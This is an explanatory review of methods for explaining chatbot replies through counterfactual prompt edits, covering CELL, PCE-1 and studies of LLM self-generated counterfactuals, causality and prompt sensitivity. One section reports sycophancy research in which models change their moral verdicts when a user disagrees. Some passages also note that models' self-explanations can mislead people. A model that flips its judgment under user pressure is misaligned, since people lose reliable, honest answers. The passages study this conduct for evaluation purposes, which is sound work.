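For the baseline, Luss and colleagues give Llama 3.1 8B the user's prompt and the original reply, and tell it to modify the prompt "with as few edits as possible" so that the new reply contradicts the original. They then send the edited prompt to the model being explained. The baseline gets one attempt, and it fails if the new reply doesn't contradict the original. For the preference score, they tell Llama to aim for a less preferable reply instead.

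Llama 3.1 8B also writes the edits when the explained model is the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. In the experiments on the 8B model, the editor and the explained model are the same, but the instruction doesn't include this fact. The baseline therefore tests how well a small model can rewrite a prompt, rather than what a model can report about itself.

For the main comparison, Luss and colleagues explained replies from Llama 3.1 8B to prompts from the Moral Integrity Corpus at seven temperatures. They used an NLI classifier to test whether each new reply contradicted the original reply. They used Prometheus 2, a model specialised in evaluating text, to judge which of the two edited prompts was closer in meaning to the original prompt.

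| Temperature | CELL's reply contradicts (%) | Baseline's reply contradicts (%) | Judge favors CELL's prompt (%) | Judge favors baseline's prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75.2 | 13.2 | 58.6 | 36.6 |
| 0.5 | 75.2 | 11.8 | 60.6 | 36.4 |
| 0.75 | 80.2 | 12.4 | 58.0 | 39.2 |
| 1.0 | 81.0 | 14.4 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| 1.25 | 85.0 | 11.8 | 50.6 | 47.6 |
| 1.5 | 84.2 | 11.8 | 53.2 | 44.8 |
| 1.75 | 83.8 | 15.0 | 56.0 | 41.6 |

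(The last two columns don't add up to 100 because the judge sometimes favored neither prompt.)

At every temperature, CELL's replies contradicted the original more than five times as often as the baseline's. The verdicts of the judge, Prometheus 2, were much closer. At a temperature of 1.25, it favored CELL's prompt in 253 cases and the baseline's in 238, a difference that chance could easily produce. At 1.0 and 1.5, the p-value from a sign test is about 0.06, so CELL's lead in the judge's verdicts is clear at only four of the seven temperatures.

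Luss and colleagues also compared the replies by preference. When both methods aimed for a less preferable reply, CELL's replies scored 0.12 to 0.20 below the baseline's on the 8B model and 0.07 to 0.14 below on the 70B model. CELL's replies scored 0.32 to 0.35 below the original replies. If these differences are roughly additive, the baseline's single edit lowered the score by about 40 to 80 percent as much as CELL did. The baseline did much better here than on contradictions, although almost any reply to a different question may look worse as an answer to the original one.

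### Judging a search by its own score

The paper names only one NLI model, so the same classifier apparently guided the search and counted the contradictions. CELL keeps trying edits until this model detects a contradiction, while the baseline never uses it.

Such a test would favor CELL even if its edits were worthless, because every edit CELL tries gives the NLI model another chance to make a mistake. Many of CELL's contradictions are surely real, but the count doesn't show how many.

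The effect of temperature, which Luss and colleagues varied to show that their results are robust, is also suspicious. CELL's rate rises from 75 percent at the lowest temperatures to about 84 percent at the highest, while the baseline's hardly changes. Replies vary more at high temperatures, so CELL may be finding more contradictions that arose at random. A simple control would be to send the unedited prompt twice and count how often the two replies contradict each other. If this happened in 10 percent of cases, most of the baseline's successes could be chance as well.

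The comparison is fairer when the scorer was not used in the search, and the paper includes one such test. Luss and colleagues used both methods to try to elicit contradictory replies, then scored the replies with the preference model SteamSHP. CELL's replies were less preferable than the baseline's by 0.04 to 0.10, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03. When SteamSHP had guided the search, the gap was as large as 0.20. CELL's advantage was therefore smaller on a score that its search had not used. But a reply can contradict another without being less preferable, so SteamSHP is no substitute for a second NLI model.

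CELL's contradiction rate here is 75 to 85 percent, but in the paper's separate tests of flip rate on the same model, it passed its threshold for 58 to 71 percent of the prompts. The rates differ possibly because CELL returns its best edit when the budget runs out, even if the score is below the threshold, and the classifier may still count the reply as a contradiction.

### One attempt against many

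The baseline tests one edit on the explained model, while CELL's searches for contradictions on Llama 2 13B averaged 18 calls even with three-word pieces. If a proposed edit works 13 percent of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts works is

1 − 0.87¹² ≈ 0.81

This would match CELL's rate in the table with fewer calls. But the attempts would not be independent, because no small edit works for some questions and the editor may keep proposing the same edit. The true rate would therefore be lower, but finding out how much lower would require running the test. Repeated attempts would also benefit from the scorer's mistakes, as CELL does.

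Some evidence suggests that more attempts help. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) reports that edits written in a single pass often fail to change a classifier's label. Its method gives the language model feedback on its edit and lets it revise. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, an attribution or a comment in plain language. The method balanced changing the label with keeping edits small better than three existing methods did. A chatbot user could give plain-language feedback by telling the editor which edit failed and what the chatbot replied.

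The choice of editor also put the baseline at a disadvantage, since someone who wanted a good edit would probably ask a stronger model. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, had seven open models edit texts to change the models' own classifications. On sentences from film reviews, 42 percent of the edits by Llama 3.1 8B worked, compared with 84 to 99 percent for the other six models. On hypothetical decisions about matters such as loans and medical treatment, 33 percent of its edits worked, compared with 84 to 90 percent for five of the others.

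In the closeness test, Prometheus 2 compared the two edited prompts even when the baseline's edit had failed. An edit that changes nothing important can be very close to the original but useless as an explanation, so comparing only the prompts for which both edits worked would be more informative. The paper reports edit distances for CELL but not for the baseline, so it doesn't show which method changed fewer words. It also doesn't mention swapping the order of the two prompts, although language model judges can favor an answer because of its position.

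### Can people predict a reply?

Luss and colleagues used a model as the judge because human evaluations are expensive. Their more fundamental reason for not running a human study was that people would have to predict the model's reply to test CELL, just as they had predicted the class in earlier studies of contrastive explanations for classifiers. The paper states that "humans cannot predict an LLM response".

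The scoring function sorts replies into two kinds, and people can try to predict the kind rather than the exact wording. For example, an experimenter could show people the question about the job offer, the advice against it and CELL's explanation, then ask them to read another version of the question and guess whether the new advice would contradict the old. If people guess better with the explanation than without it, they have learned something about the model. Yin and Neubig ran a similar test, in which graduate students predicted which of two words GPT-2 would choose.

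For open-ended replies, *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) suggests asking people to pick the model's real output from among fakes. The experimenter would have to choose fakes that someone who understood the explanation could rule out.

Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, measured how much of a free-text output a reader could anticipate. They had GPT-4 Turbo summarise news articles and give medical suggestions, and explain each output in prose. The model also broke its explanations into small units, such as the rule that a summary should include the key event. Human annotators then checked whether each expected element appeared in the model's outputs for new inputs to which the explanation applied. In summaries, 81 to 89 percent of the elements appeared, compared with 51 to 59 percent in medical suggestions.

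Explanations can make the content of a reply fairly predictable, at least for summaries. They worked less well for medical advice, which is more similar to career advice. This is only indirect evidence about CELL, because the explanations were not edits and the annotators checked predictions that followed from an explanation instead of making their own.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked people to predict a model's answers, but only to yes-or-no questions. They chose 50 questions that GPT-4 had answered and prepared seven altered versions of each. Participants predicted the model's answers to the altered questions, with and without its explanation of the original answer, and gave a confidence rating and reasons for each guess. The explanations made people's predictions more accurate. When language models made the predictions instead,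 the explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one.

The size of the improvement depended on how Hong and Roth had altered the questions. When the new version spelled out some of the relevant facts, the stronger model predicted 63 percent of the answers correctly without an explanation, so it had less room to improve. They also measured how often the predictor repeated the model's original answer. A human study of CELL would need to account for both the type of alteration and this repetition, since a badly chosen set of test questions could make any explanation look useless or excellent.

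### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would give each method the same number of calls to the explained model, say 20. After each failure, the baseline's editor would be given its previous edit and the model's reply, and try again. It would also help to include random search, which was missing from the comparison of CELL with m-CELL. The test would need to count calls to the editor too, because users may have to pay for them, whereas CELL's small infiller can run on their own computers.

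A second NLI model that neither method used would then score fresh replies to the finished edits, and people would check a sample of its scores. The researchers would also count the words each method changed on the prompts where both succeeded. CELL might still win this comparison, but probably not by 60 or 70 percentage points.

### Edits that work and edits that are small

Most research on asking a model for an edit deals with classification. The model first classifies an input. It then proposes an edit that is supposed to change its answer, called a *self-generated counterfactual*, and classifies the edited input. Researchers call the edit *valid* if the answer changes, and the share of valid edits is another flip rate.

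Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, also measured how far these edits were from the smallest one that would have worked. Finding the smallest edit is normally impossible, so they used inputs simple enough to query the model on every possibility. In one task, the model predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there were only 1,920 combinations. In the other two tasks, the model used four features to predict whether a house cost more than $1.5 million and four to predict whether a patient had heart disease.

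They defined the excess distance of a successful edit as

d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

where x is the original input, x′ is the model's edit, and x* is the nearest input that gets the other answer. The distance d is the average change over all features, with each change measured as a share of that feature's range. Suppose the model predicts a low income for a 30-year-old and, with the same education, a high income from the age of 38. Ages range from 17 to 96, so a change of 8 years is 10 percent of the range, and averaging over the two features gives a distance of 0.05. If the model proposes an age of 54 instead, the distance is 0.15 and the excess is 0.10.

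When Mayne and colleagues asked only for an edit that would change the prediction, the models nearly always succeeded, but they changed far too much. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had a flip rate of 100 percent on all three tasks, with average excess distances of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease. In 46 percent of the cases where it had to raise the price of a house above $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. A user can't learn from an explanation like this where the model's prediction changes or which feature matters most.

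When asked for the smallest possible edit, the models changed too little. The average flip rate on the income task fell from 97 to 36 percent. For o3 it was about 40 percent, although its successful edits had an excess distance of only 0.01 or 0.02. Across all models and tasks, 15 percent of the edits were the smallest possible, compared with 3 percent under the looser instruction. No model exceeded 32 percent on any task.

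These failures can mislead people. In an example from the paper, a model predicts a high risk of heart disease for a patient with a systolic blood pressure of 135, and its explanation is that it would have predicted a low risk at 110. If the edit fails, the model still predicts a high risk at 110, but a doctor who hasn't tested the edit would believe that it predicts a low risk.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out several simple causes. The conflict between keeping edits small and making them succeed remained when they reworded the instruction in twenty ways, measured distance differently or raised the temperature to 1. Unstable predictions did not explain it either, because 91 percent of Llama 3.3 70B's failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the income question. Arithmetic was not always the obstacle, since o3 correctly identified the nearest of four inputs in all 1,000 trials.

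The remaining explanation is that the models are bad at predicting their own answers. In 30 reasoning transcripts from DeepSeek-R1 70B, Mayne and colleagues found no explicit attempt by the model to predict its own answer. It often wrote about the decision boundary as if it belonged to another system. Telling the model to predict its answer to each candidate edit raised the flip rate only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent and made the edits slightly larger. Mayne and colleagues point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

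### Model size and prompting

The tasks in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* use ordinary text. Ten open models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one text entailed another. They then edited the text to change their own answer. The researchers tried three ways of asking. In the standard version, the model received only the text and its label. In another, it also had the earlier conversation in which it had classified the text. In the last version, it first listed the words responsible for its answer and then changed only those. The flip rates for three of the models were as follows:

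| Model and task | Standard (%) | With conversation (%) | Listing words first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, film reviews | 79.9 | 96.5 | 93.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, entailment | 64.8 | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, film reviews | 82.4 | 96.0 | 89.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, entailment | 87.2 | 90.9 | 87.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, film reviews | 94.0 | 84.9 | 82.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, entailment | 93.7 | 95.2 | 92.0 |

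The smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, had a flip rate of only 3 percent on film reviews with the standard prompt. On average, each doubling in size raised the flip rate by about 12 percentage points. This trend can't continue for models already above 90 percent.

Listing the words first made the edits seem more sensible but often less effective at changing the model's answer. In 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task, these edits stayed closest to the original, and in 15 they overlapped most with passages that people had marked as relevant. For Qwen 2.5 32B on film reviews, the share of changes within those passages rose from 43 to 60 percent, but the flip rate fell from 92 to 82 percent. Choosing a prompt by how sensible its edits seem can therefore lead to a lower flip rate.

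With the standard prompt, Llama 3.1 70B changed only about 12 percent of a film review. Nobody knows the smallest edit that would have worked on these reviews, so the models may have changed more than necessary here too. The flip rates also depend heavily on the test. Llama 3.1 8B had a flip rate of 80 percent on these reviews, about twice its rate on the film-review sentences that Dehghanighobadi and colleagues used.

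It is hard to say how well the newest models would do at proposing edits. The most recent models Mayne and colleagues tested, o3, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, were released in the first half of 2025, and the Llama and Qwen models in the 2026 study date from 2024. The effect of size suggests newer models might propose better edits. But Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its success at this task, and reasoning before answering didn't seem to help.

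### Using edits to find the important words

Proposing an edit might also help a model identify the words behind its answer. Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* Using 100 reviews from each of three collections, they asked the models for the most important words, either directly or after the models had written an edit that reversed the sentiment.

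To score the chosen words, the researchers blanked them out and had the same model fill the gaps to reverse the sentiment, then counted how often the model's classification changed. With two words per film-review sentence, having the model write an edit first, rather than asking it directly for the words, raised this rate from 82 to 90 percent for Llama 3 and from 77 to 82 percent for GPT-4o. With three words in long film reviews, the rates rose from 65 to 70 percent and from 44 to 46 percent. On short product reviews, one version of the method did no better than asking directly in most cases, and another sometimes did worse.

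Most of these differences amount to a few reviews out of 100, so chance could explain many of them. The score is also a doubtful measure of importance. The model may fill a gap with a short phrase, so replacing even an unimportant word can reverse a review's sentiment. For example, if "phone" is blanked out in "The phone is great", the model could fill the gap with "opposite of this phone". That would change the sentiment, but it wouldn't show that the original classification depended on "phone".

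### Why the test needs a fresh conversation

A model's answer depends on everything in the conversation so far. If a user asks a chatbot for an edit that would reverse its advice and then tries the edit in the same chat, the conversation already shows which answer the edit was supposed to produce.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues had models edit school math problems so that the answer would become a given number, then solve the edited problems with or without the earlier conversation in context. With the conversation, 86 percent of Mistral Small 24B's edits led it to the intended answer, compared with none without it. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 61 percent with the conversation and 13 percent without it.

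In one example, Llama 3.1 70B correctly calculated that a care package weighed 16 pounds. When asked to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, it changed the first weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the new problem is 22, and the model answered 26 in a fresh conversation.

Testing an edit with the earlier conversation still present can also make a good edit look bad. When Llama 3.1 8B edited the hypothetical decisions, its flip rate was 33 percent in a fresh conversation but only 9 percent with the earlier conversation present. For a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the rate on film-review sentences fell from 92 to 54 percent.

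The record may still help the model write the edit. In 12 of 20 cases in the 2026 study, the flip rate was highest when the model could see its original classification while editing the text. The test, however, should include only the edited prompt and any earlier turns that led to the original reply, without that reply or the request for an edit. CELL keeps both out of the test because it sends each edited prompt separately.

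### From labels to open-ended replies

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues left out open-ended tasks because it is hard to judge automatically whether such an answer is valid. CELL's scoring functions are an attempt to automate that judgment. With such a scorer, one could repeat most of these experiments on free text, but its errors would affect the flip rates.

Proposing an edit is also harder for free text. The editor can reverse a film review just by making it more positive or more negative, but to reverse four paragraphs of career advice, it has to find a similar question whose answer contradicts them. This may partly explain why edits by Llama 3.1 8B worked at most 15 percent of the time in the CELL experiments, compared with 65 to 80 percent on film reviews and entailment.

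CELL's baseline also includes an instruction to make "as few edits as possible", and this kind of instruction caused the sharp drop in flip rates in the experiments by Mayne and colleagues. Without this instruction, the baseline would probably produce more contradictions, but with larger edits. For the job offer, the editor might write "Give me reasons to accept this job". The chatbot would comply, and the user would learn little about why it had advised against the job.

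If a proposed edit works but changes too much, the user can shrink it with a few more queries. For a number, such as the age of 54 in the income example, the user could try the value halfway back to the original, then keep halving the interval in which the answer changes. Five calls would reduce an excess distance of 0.5 to about 0.016 along that path, provided the answer changes only once on the way. For a text, the user could remove unnecessary changes as they would from an edit that CELL found. A model told what kind of reply to aim for could also replace the infiller in CELL's search.

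## What a successful edit shows about the cause of a reply

Suppose a user finds an edit that reverses a chatbot's advice, confirms the reversal with fresh samples, and reads the replies to confirm that the scorer was right. The user would naturally say that the replaced words caused the original advice. Luss and colleagues make claims of this kind. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B about right-wing conservatism, it replied that political trends are complex. They explain this reply by saying that the model would have given the opposite answer to a question about conservatism alone. In the conversation about the roommate, they call the roommate's self-harm "the cause" of the assistant's urgent reply.

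### What the edit establishes

These claims are partly right. Someone who only looked through records of past chats might find that polite questions get longer replies, but polite people may also ask different things, which could explain the longer replies. A user who changes a few words and resends the prompt avoids this problem, because the rest of the prompt stays the same.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) quotes the philosopher David Lewis's condition that an event E causally depends on C if E would have occurred with C and would not have occurred without it. An edit tests both parts of this condition. If replies vary from run to run, one can compare the probability of E with and without C.

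A successful edit supports only the claim that, in that particular prompt, replacing the old words with the new ones makes a certain kind of reply more or less likely. The explanation "The chatbot advised against the job because it was at a startup" leaves out the new words and the rest of the prompt, and both can affect the reply.

The claim about the roommate also goes further than the edit supports. The assistant had asked whether the roommate was harming themselves or others, and CELL removed both possibilities at once, so the urgency could just as well have come from the danger to other people.

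### Deletion, masking and infilling

Suppose a chatbot says yes to "Should I accept a job at a small startup?" in 20 percent of runs. When "small startup" becomes "government agency", it says yes in 80 percent. The 60-point difference could come from removing "small startup" or from adding "government agency".

The user can also ask "Should I accept a job?" If the reply is yes in 25 percent of runs, removing the startup accounts for 5 points of the increase in yes replies and adding the government agency for 55. The edit then worked mainly because of the agency, and the startup had little effect on the original advice. If the reply is yes in 75 percent of runs, the startup was the main reason for the original advice.

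CELL's infiller usually inserts new words, so most of its explanations have this ambiguity. The edit about conservatism is easier to interpret because, according to the paper, it only removes a word.

Deleting words often leaves broken text. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad", which becomes "movie bad". A model trained on ordinary sentences may respond to such fragments in unusual ways. Goethals and colleagues replace the words with underscores instead, which indicate to the model that part of the prompt is hidden, but the model may then respond to the gap.

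Mihaila and colleagues wanted to change a text only in chosen places and keep it fluent. They started from LIME, which scores words by deleting them at random and is the basis of MExGen's C-LIME. Their version, LIME-LLM, has Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill in the chosen places and leave the rest unchanged. It creates 20 variants of each text, half meant to keep the classifier's label and half meant to change it.

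They tested how well each method's ranking of words matched the words that people had marked as reasons for the label. The test used 50 texts from each of three collections. The scores are ROC AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5:

| Method | How it changes the text | Film reviews | Hate speech | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Deletion | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| PartitionSHAP | Deletion | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
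| LLiMe | Free paraphrase | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| LIME-LLM | Infilling | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Integrated Gradients | None (uses the model's gradients) | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

LIME-LLM did best on all three collections, beating even a method with access to the model's internals. Mihaila and colleagues blame LIME's low scores on broken text, but PartitionSHAP also deletes words and scored twice as high on grammar. Something else must also have gone wrong with LIME, because it scored 0.26 and useless explanations should score about 0.5.

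The test also measures agreement with people, which isn't the same as finding what the classifier depends on. If a classifier relied on a comma, a method that correctly identified the comma would lose points. LIME-LLM may have an advantage because it prioritizes replacing words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and gives Claude a target label. Some of the agreement could therefore reflect Claude's judgment of which words matter in a film review. All the explained models were BERT classifiers, and according to the paper, the method doesn't guarantee causal faithfulness.

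The comparison with LLiMe is relevant to anyone who edits prompts. LLiMe lets a language model paraphrase the text freely, which can change vocabulary, syntax and tone all at once, so it is hard to tell which change mattered. Its low scores on film reviews and grammar fit this explanation. (On hate speech, it failed to produce a valid explanation for 86 percent of the texts, probably because of safety filters.)

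None of these methods can remove one phrase from a prompt without changing anything else. A user can address this by trying several edits, such as deleting the phrase and then replacing it with two or three bland phrases in turn. If all the edits change the reply in the same way, the original phrase probably mattered, but if only one replacement does, the new words are probably responsible.

### When either of two phrases is enough

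Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "I'm 15 and I have a clotting disorder. Should I get a tattoo?" The chatbot says no, and either the age or the disorder alone would be enough for that reply. Removing just one of them doesn't change the reply, because the other is still there. A search that tries one edit at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that neither fact matters.

Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. In Mueller's version of a standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered the bottle, so by Lewis's condition neither rock caused it to shatter.

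PCE-1 can handle such cases in principle, because it goes on to test pairs. But a prompt of 100 words contains 4,950 pairs, so testing them all with ten replies per pair takes 49,500 calls.

Even when the search finds the pair, the result is easy to misread. Compare the chatbot above with one that says no only to people who are both 15 and have the disorder:

| Facts in the question | Either fact is enough for a no | A no requires both facts |
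|---|---|---|
| Age and disorder | No | No |
| Age only | No | Yes |
| Disorder only | No | Yes |
| Neither | Yes | Yes |

For the first chatbot, PCE-1 would return one explanation containing both facts, which sounds as if they worked together, although they were actually alternatives. For the second, it would return two separate explanations, which sound like alternatives, although the facts actually worked together.

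The sarcastic argument about dog ownership may be a real example. The two sentences that PCE-1 masked together make nearly the same point, so each may have been enough to keep Llama's story negative. Alternatively, each may have contributed part of the negativity, so that the average reached zero only when both were masked.

Mueller recommends adding possible causes as well as removing them. In the tattoo example, the user would start with "Should I get a tattoo?", add each fact separately, and see that each one turns the yes into a no. CELL and PCE-1 only edit the original prompt, so neither includes this test.

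Mueller's argument is about components inside a neural network, and he notes that nobody had yet shown this kind of simultaneous overdetermination in large language models. The effects of several causes usually add up, so each one makes at least a small difference. That may often be true of phrases in a prompt too, but it doesn't help much with query access. Suppose removing the age lowers the probability of a "no" from 99.9 to 99 percent. Someone who can see token probabilities would notice that a "yes" has become ten times as likely, but someone who sees only text would need hundreds of runs to detect the change.

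### Several edits that each work

Many different edits can also each change the reply. One prompt in the toxicity study was an unfinished 17-word sentence that began "Under Bannon, Breitbart published a call" and went on to quote an appeal to raise the Confederate flag high. Llama's continuation was toxic in 9 runs out of 100. PCE-1 found five words that each reduced this to 2 or fewer when masked: "Under", "Bannon", "call", "published" and "high". For OLMo, the five words were "call", "Confederate", "Breitbart", "flag" and "high".

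There may well be more explanations, since PCE-1 stops after five. Llama averaged exactly 5.00 explanations per prompt in this study, so the search must have reached the limit every time.

If each of these effects is real, each word is a cause in Lewis's sense, much as fuel, oxygen and a spark are each causes of a fire. But a user who saw only "Under: 0 out of 100" would think this word was special. CELL stops after returning one edit, so its users always see just one word or phrase changed.

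It would help to report how many of the tested edits changed the reply. If only one of 17 words changes the reply when edited, the user has learned something about that word, but if eight do, the user has mainly learned that the reply is fragile.

### Wording that should not matter

Language models often give different answers to questions that mean the same thing. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, on paraphrased questions about facts and mathematics. They made the models deterministic, so the differences could not come from random sampling. They discarded paraphrases that failed two automatic checks for changes of meaning. Human annotators agreed that 92 to 98 percent of the remaining pairs they examined asked exactly the same thing.

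Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 percentage points, but many individual results changed, in both directions. In the worst case, 47 percent of the sets of paraphrases contained conflicting results. For a question in one of these sets, a search could find a successful edit without changing the meaning.

*When Stability Fails* (2026) reports a similar effect in a less artificial task. It compared two similar prompts that asked models to choose the top 20 genes from the same data. For some models the two prompts' lists barely overlapped, even though repeating either prompt produced nearly the same list each time. Part of the difference may be legitimate, because the prompts differed slightly in emphasis.

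Older models could be far more sensitive to the choice of prompt. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for the chat version of Llama 2 70B.

Vague prompts seem to be especially sensitive to rewording. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) rewrote 12,000 instructions in ten ways each and had a language model grade the replies from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average grades also had more consistent grades. This is partly inevitable, since grades that average close to 100 can't vary much. But when Xie and colleagues added technical terms and explicit directions to coding prompts, the variance fell by 41 percent. An edit that changes the reply to a vague prompt like "Check the inputs" is therefore weaker evidence about what caused the reply than one that changes the reply to "Validate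 function parameters".

Whether an edit changes the reply also depends on how undecided the model was. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, had eleven recent commercial models judge 240 short moral stories and measured how often they changed their verdict when a user disagreed. For ten of these models, a fairly confident opposing opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on stories where the model's verdicts had been divided than on stories where they had all agreed. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 92 points more often on its most divided stories, compared with 25.5 points on average. Claude Opus 5's verdicts did not shift on either kind of story.

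If the model was barely more likely to give one reply than another, the reply should be easy to flip, whether the user edits the question or disagrees with the model. Before editing, the user can check for this by sending the original prompt several times and seeing whether the reply changes.

Irrelevant wording can still be a real cause of a reply. If a chatbot recommends a house when someone asks about "buying" it and warns against it when they ask about "purchasing" it, the verb made the difference, but it would be a mistake to look for a reason in the verb's meaning. Synonyms help to detect this. If "purchasing", "acquiring" and "getting" all lead to different advice, the chatbot is responding to the words themselves. OLMo wrote fewer right-leaning stories after Goethals and colleagues replaced 20 words in the headlines with synonyms, which suggests that it was also responding to wording.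 If the new headlines meant the same, the meaning of those words can't have been what made the stories lean right.

### Behavior that no edit changes

Suppose a chatbot ends every reply with advice to consult a professional, and a user wants to know why it did so after a question about houseplants. No edit to the question removes the advice, so the search for a successful edit fails. Goethals and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactual explanations are poorly suited to such default behavior, and give the example of models whose political leaning stays the same whatever the prompt.

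They add that a failed search can suggest that the cause lies in the system and not in the phrasing. But the search would also fail if two phrases in the question were each enough to trigger the advice, or if the infiller never proposed the right words.

A better test is to send unrelated prompts instead of edited ones. If 30 unrelated questions all get the same advice, one can be 95 percent confident that the chatbot gives it at least 90 percent of the time. This takes 30 calls, fewer than many searches require.

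The cause may still be text that the user can't see. Companies often put their own instructions before the user's question, and one of these might require the advice. With only query access, the user can't distinguish the effect of such an instruction from a tendency learned in training.

A model's behavior can also be partly its default. OLMo's stories leaned right for 38 percent of random headlines. If masking a word in a headline lowers the rate of right-leaning stories from 80 to 40 percent, the word may explain the drop but not the remaining 40 percent.

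### Correct and useful explanations

Goethals and colleagues write that their PCEs "are correct", in that they show which elements of the input cause the model to produce outputs with the property in question. They think an explanation has to be correct to be useful, but that a correct one can still be irrelevant or misleading for a particular person.

Apart from false explanations caused by sampling noise, PCEs are correct in a narrow sense, because by definition replacing the words they identify with underscores moves the score across the threshold. The words may still not have caused the property. When "to" was masked in the headline about RFK Jr., OLMo may have reacted to the gap. If so, "to" did not cause the story to lean right, regardless of how the reader wanted to use the explanation.

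The distinction applies better to the sentence about Breitbart. "Masking 'Under' makes toxic replies less likely" can be true and still mislead someone who doesn't know that masking at least four other words has much the same effect.

### What happens inside the model

Query access shows how replies vary with prompts, but different internal processes can produce the same replies. When CELL edited a prompt to ask about the "most important" part of the model's job instead of the "worst" part, the model gave an informative answer. Luss and colleagues attribute the difference to guardrails, measures that keep a model from giving certain replies. That is plausible, but a model might also respond this way if its training data contained few texts in which an AI complains about its work. The edit can't distinguish between these explanations.

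An edit that leaves the reply unchanged is no better evidence that the model ignored the edited words. Mueller discusses a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. His survival depended on ducking, and he ducked because of the boulder, but he would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a model might correct for a spelling mistake, so removing the mistake wouldn't change the reply, even though the mistake changed what happened inside the model.

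Access to a model's internals makes these questions easier to answer but doesn't automatically settle them. When researchers switch off one component of a network, another sometimes takes over its function. Mueller points out that they may then need to intervene on several components together, just as a user may need to edit several phrases.

### Control edits

A user can detect many of these problems by comparing the edit with other edits. Huang and Zhang based their experiment on such a comparison. For every conversation in which a user disagreed with the model, they ran a copy without the disagreement and asked the model to answer again. In one part of the experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer in up to 26 percent of these copies. Without the copies, Huang and Zhang would have attributed such changes to the disagreement.

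Researchers used another control to study why a written justification sometimes made a model less likely to give in. They replaced the justification with filler of the same length, which claimed that the model had thought carefully but contained no argument. The filler preserved much of the effect, so that part came from the length and form of the text. If they had only deleted the justification, they would probably have credited the argument.

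For the question "Should I accept a job at a small startup?" and the edit to "government agency", the controls might look like this:

| Control | Example | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | The original question again | How often the advice changes by itself |
| Unrelated edit | "Should I take a job at a small startup?" | Whether almost any change would have worked |
| Deletion | "Should I accept a job?" | Whether the old or the new words made the difference |
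| Synonyms | "a new little company" and "a public authority" | Whether the effect depends on the meaning |
| Different setting | "Should my sister leave her bank for a small startup?", then the same with "government agency" | Whether the effect extends beyond this prompt |

Together with the edited question, this makes eight prompts. Running each one 20 times takes 160 calls, which is enough to detect a difference of 60 percentage points but not one of 10. The first two controls are worth running first, since they take only 40 calls. If the advice also reverses when "accept" becomes "take", there is little reason to look for an explanation specific to startups.

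## What the explanation claims about the model's preferences

With the preference score, Luss and colleagues explain a reply by saying that a slightly different prompt would have led to a "less preferable" one. They don't say who would prefer the original reply. The explanation could be just a description of how replies vary with the prompt, a prediction about what people would think of them, or a claim that the model gave the reply it liked better.

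### Three ways to read "less preferable"

Suppose a user asks how to cook rice and gets a clear recipe. CELL changes "rice" to "pasta", the model replies with an equally clear recipe for pasta, and the preference score is 0.6.

On the most modest reading, the explanation only describes how the model's output depends on its input. If the prompt had asked about pasta, the model would have given the other recipe, which the scorer rates lower. Anyone can check this by running both prompts, often enough to rule out chance if the replies vary. CELL supports this reading, in which "preferable" refers only to the score.

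The explanation could also mean that people would like the pasta recipe less. CELL supports this reading only to the extent that SteamSHP can predict which of two replies to different prompts people would prefer, and its accuracy on such pairs is unknown. Luss and colleagues probably mean something like this, since they describe SteamSHP as predicting how helpful a reply is.

The strongest reading of the explanation is that the model gave the rice recipe because it preferred that recipe to the pasta recipe. This requires that the model has preferences between replies, that it ranks the rice recipe higher, and that this ranking led to the reply. CELL tests none of these premises. The model never compares the two recipes. SteamSHP, a different model trained on people's choices, makes that comparison.

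Even if a slightly different prompt would have produced a less preferable reply, it does not follow that the model gave the original reply because it preferred that reply. Suppose one button on a vending machine gives chocolate, the next gives raisins, and most people like chocolate better. Pressing the next button would have produced a less preferable snack, but nobody would conclude that the machine dispensed chocolate because it likes chocolate.

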